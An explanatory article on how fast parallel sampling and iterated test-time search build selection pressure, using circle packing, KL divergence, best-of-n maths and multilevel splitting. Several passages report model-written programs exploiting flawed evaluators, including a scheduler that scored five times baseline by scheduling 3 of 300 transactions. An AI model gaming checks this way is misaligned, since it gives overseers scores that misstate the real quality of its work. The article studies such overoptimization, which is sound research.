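# Iterated search and parallel sampling: how fast each builds selection pressure

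## Two ways to search for a high score

In test-time search, a system generates many candidate answers from a trained model at the time of use and chooses among them, without changing the model. This suits problems where a computer can grade the answers, such as programming, scheduling and parts of mathematics. There are two basic designs. Parallel sampling draws many candidates independently and keeps the one with the highest score. Iterated search makes new candidates from the best ones so far. Both designs favour high scores, but they may build selection pressure at very different speeds.

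### Twenty-six circles in a square

A small geometry problem shows the difference. The task is to place 26 circles, which may differ in size, inside a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) write this as choosing centres (xᵢ, yᵢ) and radii rᵢ to maximise r₁ + … + r₂₆. Every circle must stay inside the square, so xᵢ and yᵢ both lie between rᵢ and 1 − rᵢ. The distance between any two centres must be at least the sum of the two circles' radii.

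A decent first answer, easily found by hand, is to place 25 circles of radius 0.1 in five rows of five and fit the 26th into a gap between four of them. The 26th has a radius of about 0.041, so the radii add up to about 2.541. Packomania, a public table of record packings, lists 2.635983 as the best known sum, which is less than 0.1 higher. The problem became a test for language models when Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) reported in *AlphaEvolve* that their program-editing system at Google DeepMind had raised the record from 2.634 to 2.635.

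The model usually writes a program that outputs the 78 numbers defining a packing, rather than writing the numbers itself. The program may construct the packing directly or, as Gideoni, Risi and Gal point out in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026), run its own numerical search and return the best packing it finds. A single attempt can therefore include a good deal of optimisation before any selection among attempts begins.

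A second program, the evaluator, runs the candidate, checks the two rules and returns the sum of the radii. On other tasks the evaluator might be a set of software tests or another language model. Its score is always a proxy for what somebody wants. For circles the proxy is about as close as a proxy can be, but some evaluators allow tiny overlaps, and Beck and colleagues found that two packings posted online as records failed their stricter check. The team also added checks to its evaluators after seeing programs exploit the original versions.

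The remaining ingredient is the base model, which is the language model as it behaves before any selection. That behaviour depends on the prompt. If the model is given a half-decent program to edit, it will produce a different spread of programs than if it sees only the task description, usually closer to the program it was given. Researchers use both setups as baselines, so some published results are less directly comparable than they look.

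### A thousand attempts, or a hundred rounds of ten

Suppose there is money for 1,000 programs. Under independent sampling, the system sends the same prompt 1,000 times, runs every program it gets back and keeps the highest scorer. This is usually called best-of-n (here, n = 1,000), or parallel sampling, because all the requests can go out at once. The thousandth attempt has the same chances as the first. If attempt 212 arranges the corners well but the middle badly, no other attempt benefits from its corners.

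The alternative generates the 1,000 programs in 100 rounds of ten. The system starts from one program and asks the model for ten edited versions, which the evaluator scores. The best of the ten replaces the starting program if it scores at least as high, and the next round edits whichever program is then in place. That program is called the incumbent, and each edited version is a proposal. This method is hill climbing, and Beck and colleagues use almost exactly this version of it, with 64 or 512 proposals a round. The incumbent's recorded score can never fall. A program with good corners can now be kept, and later rounds can improve the middle.

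A weakness of hill climbing is that if the incumbent rests on a bad idea, every later proposal is an edit of that idea. Xing, He and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs*, ran searches of 512 rounds with one proposal per round. Several stalled at poor scores on two geometry problems, though the same procedure reliably did well on the circles.

An evolutionary loop spreads that risk by keeping a population of programs instead of one incumbent. In the AlphaEvolve system, each turn of the loop draws a parent program and a few others for inspiration from a database and puts them in a prompt. The model writes changes to the parent, the evaluator scores the result, and the new program goes into the database. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the language model's job as mutation and the evaluator as the fitness function. Many systems also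 divide the population into "islands" that evolve mostly apart, so that one early success does not take over the whole population.

Tree search treats each candidate, often an unfinished one, as a point in a branching tree, with its possible continuations as the branches below it. For the circles, a point might be a packing with 20 circles placed and six to go. At every step the search chooses which point to extend, and it can return to a branch it abandoned earlier. Hill climbing, evolutionary loops and tree search are all forms of iterated search, because they build new candidates from ones they have already selected.

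A search divides its budget between width and depth. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) defines width as the number of independent runs and depth as the number of successive rounds in each run. Its experiments reach a width of 40 and a depth of 200, with one proposal per round, for a total of 8,000 programs. When a round contains several proposals, as in the circle example, describing the budget also requires the number of proposals per round.

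| Search | Width | Depth | Proposals per round | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate attempts | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| One hill climb | 1 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Ten smaller hill climbs | 10 | 100 | 1 | 1,000 |

Independent sampling and iterated search are thus two ends of one scale. Xing and colleagues make this explicit for a single run by splitting a budget of C model calls into T rounds of N proposals, so that C = T × N. With T = 1 the run is plain best-of-N. With T = C it is a single chain in which every program descends from the best one before it. (They call N "breadth", which is not the same thing as width.)

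Two searches that generate the same number of programs can use different numbers of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A request for an edit has to include the program to be edited, and often several others. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found that one evolutionary proposal on circle packing used 4.6 times as many tokens as one fresh attempt.

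### Measuring selection pressure

Selection pressure is how strongly a search favours high scores, and there are two common ways to put a number on it.

One measure is the score gained, in standard deviations of the base model's scores. In an invented example, if single attempts at the circle problem average 2.30 with a standard deviation of 0.10, a search that returns a packing scoring 2.50 has gained two standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, about one in 44 single attempts would score at least that high. This unit allows comparisons between circle packing and problems such as transaction scheduling, whose raw scores run into the thousands.

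But the measure requires a well-behaved spread of scores, which programs do not always produce. On Cloudcast, a task about planning data broadcasts, Oved and colleagues found that 38% of independent attempts returned an error instead of a score. Many tasks also have a maximum score. For example, 26 circles packed in a unit square cannot cover more area than the square itself, so the sum of their radii cannot exceed about 2.88. With the invented figures above, no amount of selection could produce a gain of six standard deviations.

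The other measure is KL divergence, which compares the distribution of outputs after selection with the base model's distribution. Write P(y) for the probability that the search returns output y, and B(y) for the probability that the base model produces y in one attempt. Then

KL = Σ P(y) · ln(P(y) / B(y)),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. The unit is the nat, and one nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.7 in probability. Suppose that one base-model program in 1,000 uses a certain clever layout, and that a search always returns a program of that kind without otherwise preferring one to another. Its KL divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats.

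Weaker selection gives a smaller divergence. If half of all attempts are valid packings and the evaluator checks only validity, drawing two and keeping a valid one where possible raises the share of valid outputs from 50% to 75%. The divergence is then 0.75 × ln 1.5 + 0.25 × ln 0.5, or about 0.13 nats. The usual formula for best-of-n, ln n − (n − 1)/n, gives 0.19. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that this formula can differ widely from the exact value, and *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses it as an upper bound.

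KL divergence is useful because it puts quite different methods on one scale. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), for instance, uses it to express the degree of optimisation both for best-of-n and for reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself. KL divergence has two drawbacks here. Its definition doesn't include the score, so a search that always returned programs with comments in Latin would register many nats but might not score any better on the circles. It is also hard to calculate for iterated search, because it depends on how likely the base model was to write the final program unaided. That probability may be far too small to estimate by sampling from the base model until the program appears.

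### The claim, in three parts

The claim at issue concerns the speed at which the two designs build pressure, and what follows from the difference. It has three parts:

1. Independent sampling buys selection pressure only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of draws. By the usual formula, going from 1,000 draws to 1,000,000 adds about 6.9 nats, for a thousand times the cost.
2. Iterated search can add pressure at every step, because each round starts from what the previous rounds have gained.
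3. Therefore the kind of search, and not just the amount of computation, decides when outputs become extreme. An extreme output is one with a very high evaluator score that the base model would almost never produce unselected.

The logarithm is a mathematical result about independent draws from a fixed source. The claim about iterated search is only that pressure *can* accumulate, and whether it does depends on the task and on how well the model edits. The conclusion is a prediction about real systems.

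People worry about extreme outputs because a very high score may come from a flaw in the evaluator rather than a better answer. In one of the scheduling experiments by Oved and colleagues, the winning program scored five times the baseline by scheduling only 3 of 300 transactions, and the evaluator accepted it. Overoptimization means pushing a proxy so far that the quality it is meant to measure stops improving or gets worse.

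Even if selection pressure grows logarithmically with independent sampling and can accumulate with iterated search, the kind of search decides when pressure builds up only under two further conditions. The gains from iteration must continue for enough rounds to matter, and independent sampling must fall short at realistic budgets. Neither is safe to assume. Gideoni and colleagues matched an evolutionary system's circle packing with 1,000 independent programs, once they had put a useful function in the prompt. An evolutionary search did find the scheduling exploit, but Oved and colleagues report that only two of that method's forty runs found it, so a single run of 200 rounds would probably have missed it.

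## What n independent draws buy

The logarithm in the claim about independent sampling comes from a short calculation about ranks. The calculation uses only the order of the scores, not their sizes, so it doesn't show how high the best score will be.

### From ranks to nats

Each possible output has a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the base model's attempts that score no higher. A packing with u = 0.9 scores at least as high as nine attempts in ten. We assume for now that scores never tie and that each output is very unlikely, so ranks run smoothly from 0 to 1. A random attempt is then equally likely to land anywhere on that scale. For example, a thousandth of attempts land in the top thousandth.

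The best of n attempts ranks below u only when all n do. The attempts are independent, so this has probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the density of the best attempt's rank, n·u^(n−1), which is concentrated near 1. With n = 10, the density is 10 at the top and about 0.02 at the median. The best attempt's average rank is n/(n + 1), which is also the chance that it beats one fresh attempt.

A single attempt has density 1 at every rank. So n·u^(n−1) is also the factor by which selection multiplies the probability of an output at rank u, and Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, write the best-of-n distribution in this form. KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor, taken over the winners:

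KL = average of ln(n·u^(n−1)) = ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u).

The average of ln u over the winners is the integral of ln u · n·u^(n−1) from 0 to 1, which equals −1/n. Therefore

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

If the winner always came from the exact top of the scale, where the factor is n, the divergence would be ln n. Winners usually fall a little below the top, which lowers the divergence by almost one nat when n is large.

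Choosing the best of ten draws gives a KL divergence of 1.4 nats from the base model, and each further tenfold increase in draws adds about 2.3 nats. Gui and colleagues derived the reweighting of the base model that wins most often against a single draw at any given KL divergence, and best-of-n's win rate is within one percentage point of that optimum.

### When the formula is too high

Language models choose from a finite set of tokens, so their outputs are discrete and the smooth scale of ranks is an approximation. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* proved that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound for discrete outputs.

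The bound is loose when the base model already has a fair chance of producing the best output, because further draws can't improve on that output once a search has found it. In the earlier case, where half of all attempts are valid and the evaluator checks only validity, the true divergence with ten draws is 0.685 nats and the formula gives 1.4. With 1,000 draws, the true divergence is still below ln 2, or about 0.69, and the formula gives 5.9.

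The same paper gives conditions for both situations. If no single output has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For a long program, δ might be one in a trillion, and the error at n = 1,000 would be at most about two millionths of a nat. For this reason, Gui and colleagues treat the formula as nearly exact for language models. But if n times the probability of the top-scoring output is well above 1, the error grows like the logarithm of that product.

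Ties can make the formula inaccurate even for long programs. If one program in 100 passes a set of tests and the search picks at random among those that pass, the divergence levels off at ln 100, or 4.6 nats, however unlikely each individual program is.

### From nats to scores

So far the size of the scores hasn't mattered. *Whether or Where?* (2026) notes that best-of-n gives the same result under any strictly increasing rescaling of the score. But how much the best score improves depends on how quickly high scores become rare, and therefore on the upper tail of their distribution.

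The best of n draws usually lies near the score that one draw in n exceeds. This rule gives the growth rate for each kind of tail:

- **Normal.** The chance of exceeding z standard deviations falls roughly as e^(−z²/2). Setting this equal to 1/n gives z ≈ √(2 ln n).
- **Exponential.** The chance falls as e^(−z), so z ≈ ln n.
- **Power law.** The chance falls as 1/z^α for some fixed α, so z grows as n^(1/α).

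The table gives the KL divergence from the formula and the average best score for a normal distribution, an exponential distribution and a power law with α = 3. Scores are in standard deviations above the base model's mean.

| Draws | KL (nats) | Best score, normal | Best score, exponential | Best score, power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 3.2 | 6.5 | 13.9 |
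| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 4.9 | 13.4 | 155 |

With ten draws, the three distributions are hard to tell apart. With a million, the best score is about thirty times as far from the mean under the power law as under the normal distribution, even though the KL divergence is the same for both.

The bare square root overestimates the average maximum. For 1,000 normal draws it gives 3.7 standard deviations, but the true average is 3.2. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) uses a standard correction that subtracts (ln ln n + ln 4π) / (2√(2 ln n)), which lowers the typical value to 3.1. The scatter around that value follows the Gumbel distribution. In simulations with 10,000 trials for each n, *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) found that this distribution closely fitted the maximum of normal draws from about n = 32 onward.

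Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study tails that fall as e^(−z^θ), including intermediate cases. For these tails, the best score grows as (ln n)^(1/θ). This gives √(ln n) when θ = 2, as in the normal case, ln n when θ = 1, as in the exponential case, and (ln n)² when θ = 1/2.

Most of the evidence on the tails of real evaluators' scores concerns reward models, which are networks trained to score text as people would. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, took two unfinished answers by a small Llama model to a competition mathematics problem and scored 5,000 completions of each. The bulk of each distribution was irregular, but the upper tail closely followed a normal curve. Zhang and colleagues likewise describe common open reward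 models as roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts. Neither observation reaches far into the tail. A sample of 5,000 contains almost nothing beyond the one-in-5,000 level, so any prediction for a million draws assumes the curve keeps its shape.

When programs are scored by other programs, the scores may not have a normal tail. Scores on the circle problem have a ceiling that cuts off the upper tail, so extra draws can only close the remaining gap. A flawed evaluator may give a few programs scores far above all the others, as happened with the scheduling exploit. One such outlier is reason to doubt a normal tail, though it isn't enough to establish a power law.

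The measured gain also depends on the units of reward. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues raised the magnitude of each reward to the eighth power, keeping its sign. This preserved the order of the outputs but turned a normal tail into a very heavy one, with θ = 1/4. The best of n then grows as the fourth power of ln n instead of its square root, even though best-of-n would select the same texts. A large gain in standard deviations therefore means little unless the reward has meaningful units, as a sum of radii does.

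Parallel sampling has a weak effect on probability, since a thousand draws can make any kind of output at most a thousand times as likely as it was. Its effect on scores depends on the tail of their distribution. With a normal tail, going from 1,000 draws to a million raises the best score by only 1.6 standard deviations. Under a power law with α = 3, the same increase multiplies the best score by about ten, so independent sampling can reach enormous scores without any iteration. The best output is still one that the base model produces about once in n attempts.

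*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that if the tail of the score distribution is no heavier than a normal one, the average gain in score can grow no faster than the square root of the KL divergence, whatever the method of selection. For normal scores, the limit is √(2 × KL) standard deviations. Best-of-1,000 has a KL divergence of 5.9 nats, which gives a limit of 3.4 standard deviations, and it achieves 3.2. Iterated search faces the same limit, so its advantage would have to come from reaching a given KL divergence with less computation.

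Zhang and colleagues explain that if a base model's scores are heavy-tailed, another distribution can stay within any chosen KL divergence of it and still have an arbitrarily large average score, because it can put a tiny amount of probability on enormous scores. Best-of-n can't do this at a fixed n, because it makes no output more than n times as likely as it was under the base model.

### Pass or fail

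Many tasks have no scale of scores at all. A proof is valid or it isn't, and a program passes its tests or fails. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

While n is much smaller than 1/p, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is close to n × p, so doubling the attempts roughly doubles the chance. It reaches about 63% at n = 1/p and about 95% at n = 3/p, so 300 attempts are nearly always enough when p is one in 100. When p is one in a million, a search of 1,000 attempts succeeds only about once in 1,000 searches. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives the same threshold of 1/p, which n has to exceed to reliably find one particular best output with probability p.

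On any one problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. But p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, varies enormously from problem to problem. Ten times as many attempts bring within reach only the problems where p is up to ten times smaller, and there may not be many of those.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) is the large early experiment on independent sampling. It drew up to 10,000 attempts per problem and measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct's coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. For several models, coverage rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of attempts. The models tested are far behind current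 ones, so the percentages are out of date.

Only the Pythia models, an older family with less training on code, failed completely, solving none of the competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts each. Selection can only multiply an existing probability of success, and for these problems that probability was apparently too small to matter.

On the same programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. If the chance of success per attempt had been 0.02% on every problem, 10,000 attempts would have solved about 86% of them. The gap shows how much the spread of difficulty matters. Most of the successes must have come from a minority of easier problems, with the chance of success on the rest far below the average.

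Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained the overall curve this way. They reanalysed the attempts by Pythia models on 128 problems from MATH, a set of mathematics questions, and confirmed that failure fell exponentially on each problem. The average over all problems behaved differently:

−ln(average success rate) ≈ a·n^(−b),

where a and b are constants for a given model and set of problems. Once most problems have been solved, the left-hand side is roughly the share still unsolved. If b is 0.5, halving that share takes four times as many attempts.

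The average changes slowly because the problems still unsolved after many attempts are increasingly those with very small p. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the power law appears when the density of problems near p = 0 behaves like p^(b−1) and, under mild conditions, only then. The distribution of difficulty therefore determines how quickly extra attempts raise the success rate, and estimating that distribution takes far fewer attempts than measuring the full curve. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) fits such a distribution to the success rates and averages 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ over it.

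All these curves assume that somebody can recognise a success. On MATH, Brown and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. When majority voting or a reward model picked the final answer, the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. With 10,000 attempts, nearly every problem had a correct answer among its samples, but these methods failed to pick one for more than half of the problems.

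Yano and colleagues explain how this can happen. With an imperfect evaluator, the search succeeds only if the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Even in favourable cases with normal scores, failure then falls roughly as a power of n instead of exponentially. If wrong answers have a lower average score but a wider spread, more draws help at first and then hurt, because the highest scores increasingly belong to wrong answers. The turn comes at around

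n = exp((difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)).

Suppose correct answers score one point higher on average than wrong ones, and the standard deviation is 1 for correct answers and 1.3 for wrong ones. The formula then gives a turning point of about 260 draws. This is roughly where the best wrong score catches up with the best correct one, but the exact optimum may be different.

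### Several filters, one pool

Practical systems often select in stages. A system might generate 1,000 programs, discard the 400 that crash, keep the 60 with the best scores, narrow those to six with a slower evaluator, and use another model to choose one. This resembles iteration because each stage selects from the programs the previous stage kept.

Filtering in four stages is still a single step of selection. The stages keep one program in 1.67, one in 10, one in 10 and one in 6. These factors multiply to 1,000, the size of the original pool, leaving one program. A fifth filter could help only if the earlier ones kept more programs.

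Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, prove that no selection rule, however it depends on the n draws, can multiply the probability of any kind of output by more than n. The final output can be of some kind A only if at least one of the draws is, and the chance of that is at most n times the chance for a single draw. The KL divergence therefore can't exceed ln n, even with a sequence of filters. Plain best-of-n already reaches ln n − (n − 1)/n when scores don't tie, so more filters can add less than one nat.

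More filters may still help, because a better evaluator can choose a better program from the same pool, but they can't add programs to that pool. The limit of ln 1,000 stops applying once the system generates new candidates from the survivors, for instance by having the model write 1,000 edits of the best 60 programs, or by choosing one block of an answer before drawing the next.

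## How keeping partial gains changes the arithmetic

*The Blind Watchmaker* (Dawkins, 1986) gives the best-known demonstration, drawn from biology, of what a search gains by building on its survivors. It distinguishes single-step selection, which sorts a collection once, from cumulative selection, in which the survivors of one sorting produce the material for the next. Sieving and best-of-n are single-step selection, while breeding and hill climbing are cumulative.

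### The weasel program

Dawkins imagined a monkey typing a line from *Hamlet*, "Methinks it is like a weasel", on a keyboard with 26 capital letters and a space bar. The line has 28 characters, so a random attempt has a 1 in 27^28 chance of matching it, or about 1 in 10^40. He estimated that a computer making independent attempts would need around 10^30 years.

His program starts from one random string of 28 characters and copies it repeatedly, with occasional random errors. It picks the copy that most resembles the target and makes the next generation from it. In three runs, the program reached the target after 43, 64 and 41 generations.

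Dawkins gave neither the number of copies nor the error rate. Elsberry wrote a working version in *The “Weasel” Saga*, with 250 copies per generation and a one-in-27 chance of redrawing each character at random. His sample run finished in 41 generations, after 10,250 strings.

The standard objection is that the program has the answer built in, whereas evolution has no target. Dawkins raised this himself and called the model misleading in that respect. His second program has no target picture. It draws branching figures from nine numbers that serve as genes, and each offspring differs from its parent by one step in one gene.

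In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, Arthur (2026) defends the fixed target as a way to ask how long a random process would take to get from a simple start to something complex that already exists. The target also makes the mathematics tractable, because it amounts to a landscape with a single peak.

The objection matters less for test-time search, because somebody has to supply an evaluator anyway. It is more important that the weasel program's evaluator gives partial credit. A string with 12 correct characters scores higher than one with 11. If the program could only check whether the whole line was right, every wrong string would score the same, so there would be no partial gains to keep.

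### A lock with 23 wheels

Arthur turns the example into a combination lock with one wheel for each letter of the line, leaving out the spaces. The lock has L = 23 wheels with b = 26 letters each. On each try, a random search spins every wheel, while a cumulative search spins only the wheels that are still wrong. The chance that a wrong wheel lands on the correct letter on a given try is p, which is 1/26 here, and γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577.

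| Search | Average number of tries | For the lock |
|---|---|---|
| Random | b^L | 3.5 × 10^32 |
| Cumulative, ordered | L/p − (L − 1) | 576 |
| Cumulative, unordered | about (ln L + γ)/p | about 97 |

At one try per second, the random search would take about 10^25 years and the ordered search less than ten minutes.

In the ordered case, a wheel can lock only after all the wheels to its left have locked. Arthur compares this to a word puzzle that turns HEAD into TAIL one letter at a time, with a real word at every step. A software equivalent would be a repair that helps only after an earlier one has been made. The first wheel takes 26 tries on average. Each later wheel adds an average of 25, because it has a 1 in 26 chance of locking on the same try as the wheel before it. The total is 26 + 22 × 25 = 576.

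In the unordered case, any wheel can lock at any time. Progress slows as the target gets closer, with the wait for the next correct letter growing from about 26/23 tries when 23 wheels are wrong to 26 tries when one is. The waits add up to 26 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/23), or about 97 tries, and the last three wheels take roughly half of that.

Wilf and Ewens (2010), in *There's plenty of time for evolution*, had already proved a more exact version of the unordered result, which gives about 95 tries for this lock. In their example, guessing a whole 20,000-letter word at once from an alphabet of 40 letters would take 40^20,000 rounds on average. If correct letters stay fixed, their formula gives about 414 rounds.

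These figures depend on a lock that in effect reveals which wheels are right. An evaluator usually returns only a total. Suppose the search respins one randomly chosen wheel at a time and keeps the change unless the number of correct letters falls. The average then rises from 97 tries to about 26 × 23 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/23), or 2,200, which is still far below 10^32.

Running more attempts in parallel helps random search only a little. Arthur calculates that a billion random tries can find a sequence of about six letters. A billion parallel searches with a billion tries each would reach only about 12 letters, because each extra letter multiplies the number of tries needed by 26. In his simulations, random search with many parallel attempts could beat cumulative search on short targets, but cumulative search always won once the targets were long enough.

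### When gains slip away

The formulas assume that a correct letter stays correct. Arthur then lets each correct wheel respin with probability ν on every try. Above a critical value of ν, which he calls the error threshold, the search loses gains as fast as it makes them and becomes effectively random. When all wrong wheels respin on every try, the thresholds are:

- **Ordered:** ν = b / ((b − 1)(L + 1)), which is 4.3% for the lock.
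- **Unordered:** ν = 1 / ((b − 1)(L − 1)), which is 0.18%.

In the long run, each wheel switches from wrong to right as often as from right to wrong, which determines the share of the time that it is right. The unordered threshold comes from Arthur's requirement that this share be at least 1 − 1/L. At the threshold, all 23 wheels are right at once about 36% of the time.

Success becomes rarer gradually as the error rate rises past the threshold. At ten times the unordered threshold, the whole line is right about once in 5,500 tries. At ν = 10%, it is right about once in 3 × 10^12. The tolerable error rate is also lower for longer targets, because both thresholds scale roughly as 1/L.

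A hill climb that replaces its incumbent only with something at least as good can't lose gains in this way, but too much change still harms it by making nearly every proposal worse than the incumbent. When 27 of the 28 characters are right in Elsberry's program, the average copy loses almost one of them, but selection can compensate because about 94 of the 250 copies lose none. If the chance of redrawing each character were one half instead of one in 27, a copy would keep all 27 only about twice in 100 million. The program would then lose most of its progress in the next generation.

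### Rare events without a target

Engineers and physicists use the same arithmetic to study events too rare to simulate directly, such as the failure of a reliable system. Their method, multilevel splitting, needs only a score and a threshold. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (Cérou and Guyader, 2014) traces the method to 1950s work on particle transmission and the shapes of polymers, and compares it to a genetic algorithm with mutation and selection.

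Suppose that a random output exceeds some very high score with probability 10^−20. Seeing this happen once would take about 10^20 independent draws. Multilevel splitting gets there in stages:

1. Draw 1,000 outputs and find the score that the best 100 reach.
2. Discard the other 900 and copy the survivors until there are 1,000 again.
3. Change each copy at random, but undo any change that takes it below that score.
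4. Find the score that the best 100 of the new set reach, and repeat.

Each stage keeps a tenth of the outputs, so 20 stages reach a probability of 0.1^20 = 10^−20. With 1,000 draws per stage, this takes 20,000 draws. If the draws in each stage were independent, the estimate of the probability would have a relative standard error of about 40%, which is small for a probability this low.

In *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014) compared how much computation the two methods need for equal accuracy. Direct simulation needs about 1/(p·ε²) draws to estimate a small probability p with relative error ε. Splitting needs about ((ln p)² − ln p)/ε², not counting the work of sorting. For p = 10^−20 and a relative error of 10%, direct simulation needs about 10^22 draws and splitting needs about 220,000.

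The saving depends on step 3. Without it, the 1,000 outputs would be copies of 100, and further selection would soon exhaust their variety. Cérou and Guyader give two conditions for the moves. First, the moves must be reversible with respect to the original distribution, meaning that when outputs follow that distribution, moves from x to y are as frequent as moves from y to x. Second, an output must stay where it is if a move would take it below the current level. Together, these conditions ensure that the moves preserve the distribution of outputs above the level.

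The moves must also change a copy enough that it no longer resembles its parent, but not so much that it nearly always falls below the level. Bréhier and colleagues assume perfect, independent draws above each level, which they call a "severe limitation" in practice. If each copy needed 20 moves instead of one, the 20,000 draws would become roughly 400,000. If the moves could never reach some of the high-scoring outputs, any realistic number of moves might be too few.

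Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) applied the method to language models in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They estimated how often random prompts trigger extremely long answers and, on most of their models, highly repetitive ones. A fixed rule turns a list of normally distributed random numbers into a prompt. Each move changes the numbers slightly while preserving their normal distribution, then sends the new prompt to the model. If the answer is less severe than the current level requires, the method returns to the previous prompt. They tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found severe cases with as few as 200 evaluations. The estimated probabilities apply only to this artificial distribution of prompts, not to ordinary use.

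*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses the same sequence of discarding, copying and refreshing, with moves guided by the gradient of the score.

A language model's edits to a program aren't guaranteed to satisfy the first condition. A search using such edits may still improve scores well, but its survivors aren't a fair sample of the base model's best outputs. Multiplying the fractions kept in each round therefore doesn't give the probability that the base model would have produced those survivors.

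When the conditions hold, splitting and independent sampling can be compared directly in nats. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* analyses a procedure that draws independent outputs until one passes a threshold. If a single draw passes with probability w, the procedure takes 1/w draws on average, and its result has a KL divergence of ln(1/w) from the base model. For w = 10^−20, that is 46 nats for an average of 10^20 draws. Ideal splitting targets the same distribution and the same 46 nats, adding 2.3 nats at each stage.

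### Adding up standard deviations

A statistical model shows how quickly the score itself can rise. In this model, the search starts from an average output of the base model and makes ten edits. The edits' scores follow a normal curve centred on the score of the output being edited, with the same standard deviation as fresh draws from the base model. The next edits' scores are centred on the best score of the ten, so the search keeps all of each gain.

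The best of ten normal draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a hundred rounds add about 154 standard deviations. A single best-of-1,000, which uses the same number of candidates, adds 3.2. If the base model's scores were exactly normal, matching the hill climb with independent sampling would take more than 10^5,000 draws.

No real search could sustain this rate for long. With the invented standard deviation of 0.10 for the circle problem, the ceiling is less than six standard deviations above the average attempt, so a hill climb gaining 1.54 standard deviations per round would pass it in the fourth round.

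The assumption about the size of edits also favors iterated search. An edit usually changes a small part of a program, so the edited program may score close to the incumbent. If the standard deviation of edits' scores is only 2% of that of fresh draws, each round adds 0.031 standard deviations instead of 1.54. A hundred rounds then add 3.1, slightly less than one best-of-1,000. For the circles, edits this small would typically change the sum of the radii by about 0.002.

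The break-even point depends on the design of the search. The next table shows three ways to divide the same 1,000 proposals, with gains measured in standard deviations of the base model's scores.

| Rounds | Proposals per round | Gain, edits as varied as fresh draws | Gain, edits 2% as varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 25 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 154 | 3.1 |
| 500 | 2 | 282 | 5.6 |

With two proposals per round, the hill climb still beats best-of-1,000 when edits vary 2% as much as fresh draws. If the first of the 100 rounds consists of ten fresh draws, the variation edits need to break even falls from 2.1% to about 1.1% of that of fresh draws. A hybrid search can therefore use fresh draws for its first large gain and small edits for the rest.

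The gain per round also shrinks if the average edit makes the incumbent worse. When each round keeps the best of ten edits, an average loss of 1.54 standard deviations of the edits' scores would cancel the gain, much as errors cancel progress on the lock. If part of a high score is luck that the next round doesn't inherit, only the inherited part accumulates, as in the breeder's equation in genetics. The model also assumes that edits remain equally useful as the score rises, which depends on the shape of the landscape.

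### Adding up nats

KL divergence also accumulates over rounds, and its upper bound holds even if scores aren't normally distributed. Suppose the best of n proposals always replaces the incumbent. Given the incumbent, each round is an ordinary best-of-n among edits to it, so the round's KL divergence from making one edit without selection is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For a sequence of random choices, the divergences of the individual steps add up, each averaged over the ways the earlier steps could have gone. Looking only at the final output, and ignoring the path to it, can't increase the total. After T rounds, therefore,

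KL ≤ T × (ln n − (n − 1)/n).

For 100 rounds of best-of-ten, the limit is 140 nats, compared with 5.9 for one best-of-1,000.

*CoDe* (2025) uses this bound for image generators that turn noise into a picture over many small steps. Its method selects among N partly finished images after every block of B steps, so T steps contain T/B rounds of selection. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* similarly extends its own bound to language-model answers chosen block by block. Without selection, both processes are just the base model producing an image or a text, so the bound limits the distance from the base model.

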